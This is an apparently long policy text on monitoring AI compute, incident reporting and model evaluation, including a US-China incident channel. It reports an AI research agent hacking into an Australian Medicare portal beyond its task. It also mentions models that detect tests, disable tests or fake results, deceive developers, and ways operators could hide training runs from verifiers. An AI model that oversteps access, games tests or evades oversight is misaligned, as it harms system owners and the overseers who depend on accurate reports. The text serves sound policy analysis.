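Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly what an H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so assume they achieve 40% of their peak speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

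Anyone looking for a site like this has a good chance of finding it. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and networking, it needs about 140 MW of IT power, and cooling and other overheads bring the total to 170–200 MW. Colossus 2 at one stage had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, so at the same ratio this site would have about 85. It would cost around $5 billion, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt.

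An observer has to estimate the site's computing power from its 85 chillers, and the estimate depends heavily on which chips the site uses. With the chips that Epoch AI believes were in Colossus 2 in late 2025, 140 MW would power the equivalent of about 163,000 H100s. With the Huawei chips that Epoch AI assumes are at a site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, it would power the equivalent of about 67,000.

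The observer does not know how long a run lasted or how efficiently it used the chips, but can still set an upper limit. If the site has 100,000 H100s, it cannot perform more than about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days using 16-bit numbers, even at constant full speed. A tenth of those chips, at 40% of peak speed, would take about two and a half years to match the original run. An estimate of capacity is therefore more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving that one took place.

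The same 85 chillers could be cooling one training run, hundreds of small experiments, or a chatbot service with millions of users. Drone video and thermal images can help show whether a site is running, but not what the chips are computing. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, and its sources for the first two are about the companies' deals. At other sites, even the owner of the chips can be a guess. In October 2026 the analysts changed the owner listed for one Chinese site from VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)".

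### The same run on ten sites

A developer who wanted to avoid attention could divide the 100,000 chips among ten data centres.

| | One site | Each of ten sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| IT power | 140 MW | 14 MW |
| Chillers, at the Colossus 2 ratio | about 85 | eight or nine |
| Above Epoch AI's usual 100 MW threshold | yes | no |

An observer could still find each building, and might find a permit for its generators. The chips would also appear in the manufacturers' sales. But a 14 MW data centre is ordinary, and images would not show that it is linked to the other nine by fibre-optic cable and an agreement between the operators.

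Splitting a training run across sites can make it slower or less effective, because chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging what they have learned. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending that much between sites over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes nearly three minutes, which is too slow if the sites must exchange updates every few seconds. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges. If the sites synchronised every three hours, the transfer would take up less than 2% of the time, though the model might learn somewhat less from each FLOP.

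Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that this matters most when somebody has a reason to hide. Without restrictions, developers will probably train their largest models in a few large data centres, where satellites can find them. If states agreed to forbid large training runs, a violator would spread the chips out. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might then have to monitor even relatively small data centres, for example those with 5,000 chips, because they could contribute to a joint run. In the example above, 5,000 chips would need about 7 MW.

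### Following the chips

For this reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings. A few companies make the chips, and a regulator could begin at the factory or with a declaration from each owner. Inspectors would then count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Inspectors could start immediately with existing technology, but only if governments let them in. Export controls make this easier because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree.

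Another approach is to have the chip report its own location. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem closer. Replies to servers in several places narrow the location to a region, which may be enough to show that the chip is still in the country that imported it without revealing the exact building.

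The method fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because a computer near the server can then answer for the chip after it has been moved. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect chips to need better protection against tampering first. Chips already in use would need an extra processor beside them. Unlike satellite tracking, the check also needs the owner's cooperation. Radar can find a satellite whose operator has stopped answering, but a chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or in another country.

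### The American rule on remote access

A chip's location does not show who is using it, because a company can rent computing power in another country over the internet. Until recently, American export controls did not cover such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing remote computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore lawfully rent one in a third country.

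The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed American export rules on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, in any other country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

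The threshold for "significant" is an aggregate total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip from the worked example performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 16,000. It would take 750 of these chips to reach the threshold, and together they would need about one megawatt of power.

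The bureau cannot find a rental that small from above, so it relies on sellers and data centres to investigate their customers and who ultimately owns them. The rule addresses the ten-site problem on paper by adding together "linked data centers" that share work over a network. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A customer could still hide behind an intermediary, and an exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the use.

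The rule gives the American government records of who uses computing power, which satellite images cannot provide. The government already requires similar information from applicants for licences to export certain chips to China, who must give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of remote users in China and seven other places. A qualified laboratory must also test each shipment. Unlike Epoch AI's estimates, these records come from companies that must cooperate to stay in business, and other governments have no right to see them.

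### Finding out what the chips are doing

Proposed treaties that would cap the size of training runs need evidence of how chips are used, not just where they are. Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways to get it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed many of the same methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews. Both groups broadly agree that the simplest methods are ready and the most precise ones are not.

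| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and cameras | Declared chips are where their owner reported them | Could start now, given access |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Almost any violation, including a hidden site | Mostly ready, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Almost any violation | In use, but hard for third parties to check |
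| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the chips did the work their operator declared | Needs further research; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Logging built into chips | What each chip ran, in most detail | Serious unsolved security problems; may require new chips |

Several of the technical methods depend on compute accounting, in which the operator declares everything its chips did and a verifier checks whether the declared work adds up to the available time. In the worked example, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the operator can convincingly account for 90% of them, the remaining 21.6 million chip-hours would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a small gap in a large site's records can hide a substantial run.

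A verifier could test the declarations by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. Scher and Thiergart call building such a data centre "a tall order", since each government would have to believe that the other could not steal its models there. Power measurements alone are unlikely to be enough, because a determined state could disguise one kind of work as another.

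Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because 100,000 fragments of text a second amount to less than a megabyte. But joining a training run on the trillion-parameter model would require sending two terabytes at every exchange, which would take 23 days at a megabyte a second. Inspectors would need access to the building to check the cables, but they would not need to see the operator's code.

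Another option is a secure processor, attached to existing chips, that could compare what a chip holds in memory with the work the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for testing and installation in under two years, but most of the methods in their survey need years of research. Baker and colleagues also think technical methods need years of research, and expect that states could evade them until it is done. They hope that several imperfect methods together would catch what each one misses, and warn that careless verification could leak secrets or concentrate power.

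Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. Many people have to know about a large training project, and any of them might report it. A report is less likely if fewer, more loyal people are involved, and a government can threaten its own staff. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a less robust supplement, whereas the whole catalogue of objects in orbit is based on independent observation.

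### How far observers can see, check and act

The argument from space tracking requires that others can observe the thing tracked without its owner's consent, and this is possible for large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction of a Chinese site from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The analysts judged that its first building was running in June 2025, partly because spinning cooling fans left coloured smears in a satellite image. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building but none above the next, where a crane was still standing, so they did not yet count the second as fully operational. By August they estimated that the site had 170 MW of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of their estimate for Colossus 2. They also used company disclosures and a local government announcement, but the images did not depend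 on Chinese help.

Satellites can't show what a data centre is running, and they are less useful for finding smaller sites. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would probably find more than Epoch AI's 46%, but a 14 MW data centre would look as ordinary to the agency as to anyone else.

Any government can check the data on large sites fairly well by buying satellite images and comparing its own estimates with Epoch AI's. Owners also sometimes disclose figures later. Epoch AI calculated that the chillers at Colossus 2 could support 200 MW, and a company filing gave the first group of chips there as about 210 MW. Trackers still disagree about some sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected the Amazon site in Indiana to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies,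 as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so outsiders cannot easily find out why the two disagree.

A warning about computing power arrives much earlier than a collision warning in space. Large sites typically go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch AI forecasts some sites' growth as far ahead as 2028. Colossus 2, though, had its first chips running only about eight months after the land was cleared. It is less clear how the recipient can use the warning time, because an estimate of 100,000 chips doesn't identify a particular danger to avoid.

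The United States can act on such information because it controls exports of many of the chips, and the November rule lets it refuse a licence before a foreign data centre expands. A government without that control can ask the builder's government what the site is for, prepare its own defences, or try to persuade the United States to withhold the chips.

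## Warning other countries of AI incidents

Other countries usually learn of an AI incident because someone reports it to them, so a shared catalogue of incidents would depend on who is required to report what.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident, as defined earlier, is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its developer's control. The definition has to be wide enough to catch early signs of danger, but not so wide that officials stop reading the reports.

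The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, counts as an incident because the developer loses control of the model. The thieves can run it and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. This holds even though the theft itself injures nobody and the AI system has done nothing. A company that publishes its weights also gives up control, but publication doesn't count because the company chose it.

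In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal research agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal of the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. The World Internet Conference's narrower definition, which requires actual harm, would probably exclude this case. The second half of the wider definition includes it, and should, because an agent that breaks into a statistics portal might break into something more important next time.

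Agents often overstep their instructions in small ways, such as by editing a file the user asked them to leave alone. A sensible threshold for warning other countries would be that the agent got past a security barrier or acted on a system without its owner's consent, and the Medicare agent did both.

A fraudster might use an ordinary chatbot to write convincing emails and empty his victims' bank accounts. The harm is serious, but the chatbot did what it does for any customer. If such cases counted as incidents, the catalogue would fill up with everyday crime that the police already handle. But if the fraudster had found a way around the chatbot's safeguards that also worked on other companies' models, foreign governments would want to know about the method, though the fraud itself would hardly matter to them.

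### Who reports incidents now

Two public databases collect AI incidents from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find news stories and group those about the same event. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, lets anyone submit an event for its editors to review. Neither database can warn anyone of an incident that the press has not yet heard about, and OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for weeks before the Australian government did. The databases are more useful for studying which kinds of failure recur.

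Mandatory reporting can reveal incidents that would never reach a newspaper. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which several large developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines according to the type of harm. The Act's separate duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, does not apply yet. In the United States, California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

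| Source | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Can foreign governments see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD monitor | software that scans the news | the public | after press coverage | yes |
| AI Incident Database | anyone, with editors' review | the public | usually after press coverage | yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | the developer | the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU members may; others have no right to |
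| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the provider | the authority of the country where it happened, which tells the Commission | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive cases | as above |
| California's SB 53 | the developer | the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | no, apart from an anonymised yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | the developer | a state office | 72 hours | no provision for it |

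None of these laws requires a warning to a government outside the EU or the United States. SB 53 allows California to pass its reports to the federal government but has no provision for sending them to other countries.

The laws also cover different incidents. Under the European code, a developer has five days to report a theft of model weights. SB 53 covers a theft or a loss of control only if it results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI, a Californian company, to report the Medicare breach, because the breach injured nobody. The fraudster's emails would probably fall outside both regimes.

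### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The first arrangement meant to let rival governments warn each other about AI came out of a series of summits in 2026. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. A day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).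 The United States had left its export controls on chips out of the proposal, avoiding an argument the two sides were unlikely to settle.

Trump and Xi agreed on a channel that week in Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), calls it "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump wants to replace AI in all American documents because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The two terms therefore probably cover the same thing. But if an American official read "super intelligence" as meaning only the most advanced systems, the United States would have promised less than China.

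Neither text goes much further. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and ABC News called the one-page Chinese statement light on details in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so this administration may not want to go beyond a two-country channel.

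Bessent gave the fullest official description in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. Each would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the speech, mentions the dialogue but not the channel.

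Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. In *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), BigGo Finance took this as a sign that no effective framework existed yet. The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Bessent said on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later neither side had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The governments had still not published a definition of an incident or said that the channel was running.

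Just before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was still unclear from the public statements what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, and what should happen after an alert.

American officials have described the threshold differently each time. In September Bessent proposed covering incidents that could affect national security, the fact sheet then covered "SI incidents" of any kind, and by November Bessent was talking about "serious" ones. The Medicare breach clearly fits the fact sheet's wording, but officials could reasonably disagree about whether it fits the other two. The channel would not have helped the victim under any of the three wordings, because it was Australian. Space Command sends collision warnings to whoever operates the satellite, but a bilateral channel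 reaches only two countries.

Staffing has already caused trouble once. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings, an American research institute, calls this a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier dialogue, while several ministries supported the lead agency on the Chinese side. The current channel is largely the work of a finance minister. An alert about a misbehaving agent needs to reach, at any hour, someone who can read server records and has the authority to wake a minister.

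A duty to reply would be the easiest of the three to write down. Without one, a sender can't tell whether the other side is investigating, disagrees or never opened the message. After the Starlink dispute of 2021, the US and China disagreed about whether China had sent any emails. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

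### One incident as a warning message

A conjunction data message, the standard collision warning for satellites, works partly because every operator knows which facts it will contain. Enough has been published about the Medicare breach to draft a similar warning for an AI incident. In the hypothetical example below, the United States passes a warning to Australia on the day OpenAI sent its own. The facts come from OpenAI's email and Information Age's timeline, but the suggested actions and the reply deadline are invented.

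| Field | In a collision warning | For the Medicare breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects involved | two satellites, or a satellite and debris | an OpenAI research agent without the usual safeguards; the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| Time | time of closest approach | 18 June 2026, 18:00–19:00 UTC; developer aware by 12 August |
| What happened | expected miss distance | the agent ran instructions through the public reporting page, read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file |
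| How certain | uncertainty in both positions | entry: almost certain; no patient records reached: developer found no evidence, nobody else has checked |
| Still going on? | not needed | no sign of continuing access, but the security hole may still be open |
| What the recipient can do | left to the operator | close the hole; examine server records for that hour; check whether anyone else used the same hole |
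| Reply | not required | acknowledge to a named duty officer within 24 hours |

Incident warnings need a convention even for dates. Information Age puts the breach at around four to five in the morning on 19 June, Australian eastern time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated it to 18 June. Both dates are right if he was using American or universal time, but an engineer who searched the wrong day's records would find nothing.

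Certainty is harder to express. A collision warning concerns one future event, so the operator can give a single probability. An incident report makes several claims about the past, and the sender may be sure of one and guessing at another. "No evidence" is especially ambiguous, because it can mean either that complete records show the agent never touched patient data or that the records are too thin to tell. Poor tracking can similarly make a dangerous pass look safe. OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so its staff can't have examined each run closely. A good message would therefore state which records the developer searched and what the search could have missed.

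The delays also show how much a better channel could have helped:

- OpenAI had documented the breach internally 54 days after it happened, on 12 August at the latest.
- It took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and then wrote to an address that Services Australia uses for tip-offs from the public.
- Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, five days after it arrived.
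- The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

A direct line between governments could have shortened the delays after the first 54 days. If SB 53's 15-day limit had applied, it would have required a report by 27 August. But no channel can pass on an incident that the developer has not noticed, and noticing it took the longest in this case. The 19th squadron, by comparison, checks for collisions at least once a day.

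### When the sender is the party at fault

A collision warning comes from an outside observer. The squadron in Virginia tracks both objects, usually owns neither, and doesn't need permission from the operator of the satellite at risk. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had caused the problem and was also the main source of information about it. It decided when to write, to whom, and in how much detail. To its credit, it did write, apparently without a legal duty to, and offered to brief the Australian security teams and supply evidence. But Services Australia started investigating only after the email arrived, and might still not know about the problem if OpenAI hadn't written.

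The US-China channel would add a second reluctant party, the government, because each government would report on models from its own country. For the US to warn China, an American company would first have to tell the US government, and officials would then have to be willing to tell Beijing. A warning from China would require the same two steps. If either step fails, the other country receives no warning and cannot tell this apart from a month without incidents.

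The argument from space tracking first assumes that outsiders can observe an object without its owner's consent, which is mostly untrue of AI incidents. Nobody outside a company can see an agent escape its restrictions on the company's own servers, or a model deceive the people testing it. Outsiders can see more when an incident reaches somebody else's computers, because the victim has its own records and a security firm that protects many customers may notice the same intruder at several of them. They could build a partial catalogue of these incidents, somewhat as ESA and others identify fragments from a break-up in orbit that the owner has said nothing about. The catalogue would leave out near misses that stay inside a company, which are the earliest warnings.

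The fourth premise is stronger, because recipients can often act on a warning. Services Australia was repairing its systems while it was still checking OpenAI's claim. Even a warning almost three months late was useful, because other intruders could have used the same vulnerability. A foreign government can do less about a theft of model weights. It can't get the copy back, but it can strengthen its defences against whatever the model is good at and watch for signs that the model is being used.

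LaRoche's worry suggests that a warning could also lead a country to hold back. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government network by accident, a warning could persuade Beijing not to treat the break-in as espionage and retaliate. It would have to arrive within hours, before Chinese investigators reached their own conclusion. It would also do little good without proof, since a government caught spying could blame a runaway AI too.

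That is a problem for the fifth premise, that others can check the data at least in part. Services Australia could check some of what OpenAI told it. Its staff and penetration testers, who probe systems for weaknesses, confirmed that the hole existed, and the portal's records might show what the intruder did. But only someone with access to OpenAI's records could confirm which model was responsible, what OpenAI had told it to do, or whether it had broken into other portals that day. Other governments could check even less, because they had neither the server nor the agent.

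## Measuring what AI models can do

A catalogue of models would be based on capability evaluations rather than reports of past events. How much other governments could trust the results depends on how good the tests are and who can run them.

### How an evaluation works

Most evaluators use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, recommends that evaluators first define what they want to measure. Multiple-choice questions about computer security, for example, test knowledge and may reveal little about whether a model can break into a network. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because if every strong model answers nearly everything correctly, the scores won't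 show which is better. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may simply have memorized the answers.

Evaluators run the model on each task several times because its answers vary. A program can score tasks with a checkable result, such as code that has to pass a test. Evaluators often use another language model to grade open-ended answers and compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

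Evaluators also have to adjust the prompts and settings to bring out the model's ability, which specialists call elicitation. If they do this on the same tasks they use for the reported score, they may end up with a prompt that suits only those tasks. The network therefore suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the rest only for the final score. This makes the final score less precise because it rests on fewer tasks. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, it might rest on 25, and a model that solved 15 of those could have a true success rate between about 40% and 80%.

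### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that solves a task fairly has the ability to solve it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or not have been asked in the right way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, met this problem when it changed the software that connects models to their tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. With the old software, o3 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 94 minutes. With the new software, the figure was 78 minutes.

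Many models can spend more computing time reasoning before they answer, which usually improves the result but costs more. A user with a larger budget than the evaluators may therefore get better results from the same model. Safeguards can also lower a score, because a refusal counts as a failure. Some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The network advises evaluators to report any case where a model's output mentions these signs, but a model may detect them without mentioning them.

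The error bars on a score allow for luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, but not for an ability that no prompt brought out. A score can also be too high, because a model may find the answers online, disable the tests that its code is supposed to pass, or find a solution file left in the test environment. A score is a lower bound on the model's ability only once the evaluators have ruled out such shortcuts, and even then it describes performance in the test environment, which may be easier than the real world.

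### How access changes the test

Anyone with enough chips can test an open-weight model, one whose developer lets people download it. They can run it as often as they like and remove its safeguards through training before testing it. Different testers can still get different results, because a model may perform worse on badly configured software or with its numbers rounded to save memory. The network recommends checking a few results against published scores before starting the full test.

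Closed models are available only through a company's service. Customers can send them questions, but the safeguards stay on, and the company can change the model or close the account. When the American and British governments compared models' hacking skills in July 2026, they tested the American closed models with these safeguards disabled. An outsider with an ordinary account would have met more refusals and probably recorded lower scores. Two careful evaluators can therefore get different results on the same model if the company gives one of them better access.

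Developers also have models that they have not released, or that they use only internally. Outsiders can test these only if the developer gives them access, and may not know that a particular model exists.

### The international network

The network behind the July guide began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted its present name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

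In February 2026 the network published eight areas of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.) Evaluators should:

- state their objective before they start;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its typical performance;
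- build in quality checks, such as reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- include uncertainty estimates and realistic conditions;
- consider other languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first on a limited budget, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three members' answers from the summer. France's institute would start by asking which decision the result will inform, and Singapore's covered how to test whole systems. Canada's proposed being open about methods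 while withholding sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards.

The July guide covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out AI agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. These are the most important parts for a warning service. Members plan to take up agents next. So far they have agreed on methods, but neither document sets up a shared list of results. The American government also wants its participation in the network to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

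### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models and publishes the results. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs TraCSS. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). According to Digital Today, the test used nine benchmarks in five areas and ranked the model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's own paper estimated a gap of three to six months and compared the model with more recent American ones, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The choice of benchmarks may explain much of the difference, and each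 side had a reason to prefer its own figure. Anyone can download the model and repeat the public tests, but CAISI also uses private benchmarks in at least some of its work. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also means outsiders can't check the score.

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. CAISI (2026) published the first results a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to make the weights public. Because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, the evaluators could run only a few tests. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of such attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. With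 no successes in 41 tasks, its true rate of gaining full control on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%.

The evaluators also asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

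All three models either had open weights or were about to. The published tests therefore say little about what Chinese developers keep to themselves.

### Time horizons

Independent testers include Artificial Analysis, which compares many models on a common set of benchmarks, and METR, whose best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability.

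METR collects software tasks, measures or estimates how long each takes a person, and records which ones the model completes. It then fits a curve to the model's chance of success, p, which falls as the human time, t, gets longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

H is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals H. The parameter b sets how steeply the curve falls. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

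Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon of public models was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In January, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Two organisations that timed people differently could therefore report very different horizons for the same model while agreeing on how fast models were improving.

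*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the time horizons of 26 AIs and finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizon also describes tasks whose results evaluators can check. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts on METR's scale with data from inside two companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecasts were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those forecasts were extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the comparison doesn't show that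 METR measured its own tasks badly. But a government should not take a 27-hour horizon to mean that a model can do any 27-hour job.

### How quickly an entry goes out of date

Suppose a catalogue lists the best public model's time horizon as ten hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model six months later will have a horizon of about 32 hours. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months, and at that rate the entry would go out of date more slowly.

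| Age of the entry | Understatement if horizons double every 3.6 months | Understatement if they double every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

Claims about the best available model go out of date fastest. An entry for a particular model stays accurate for longer, though its users may later find better prompts and tools that let it do more.

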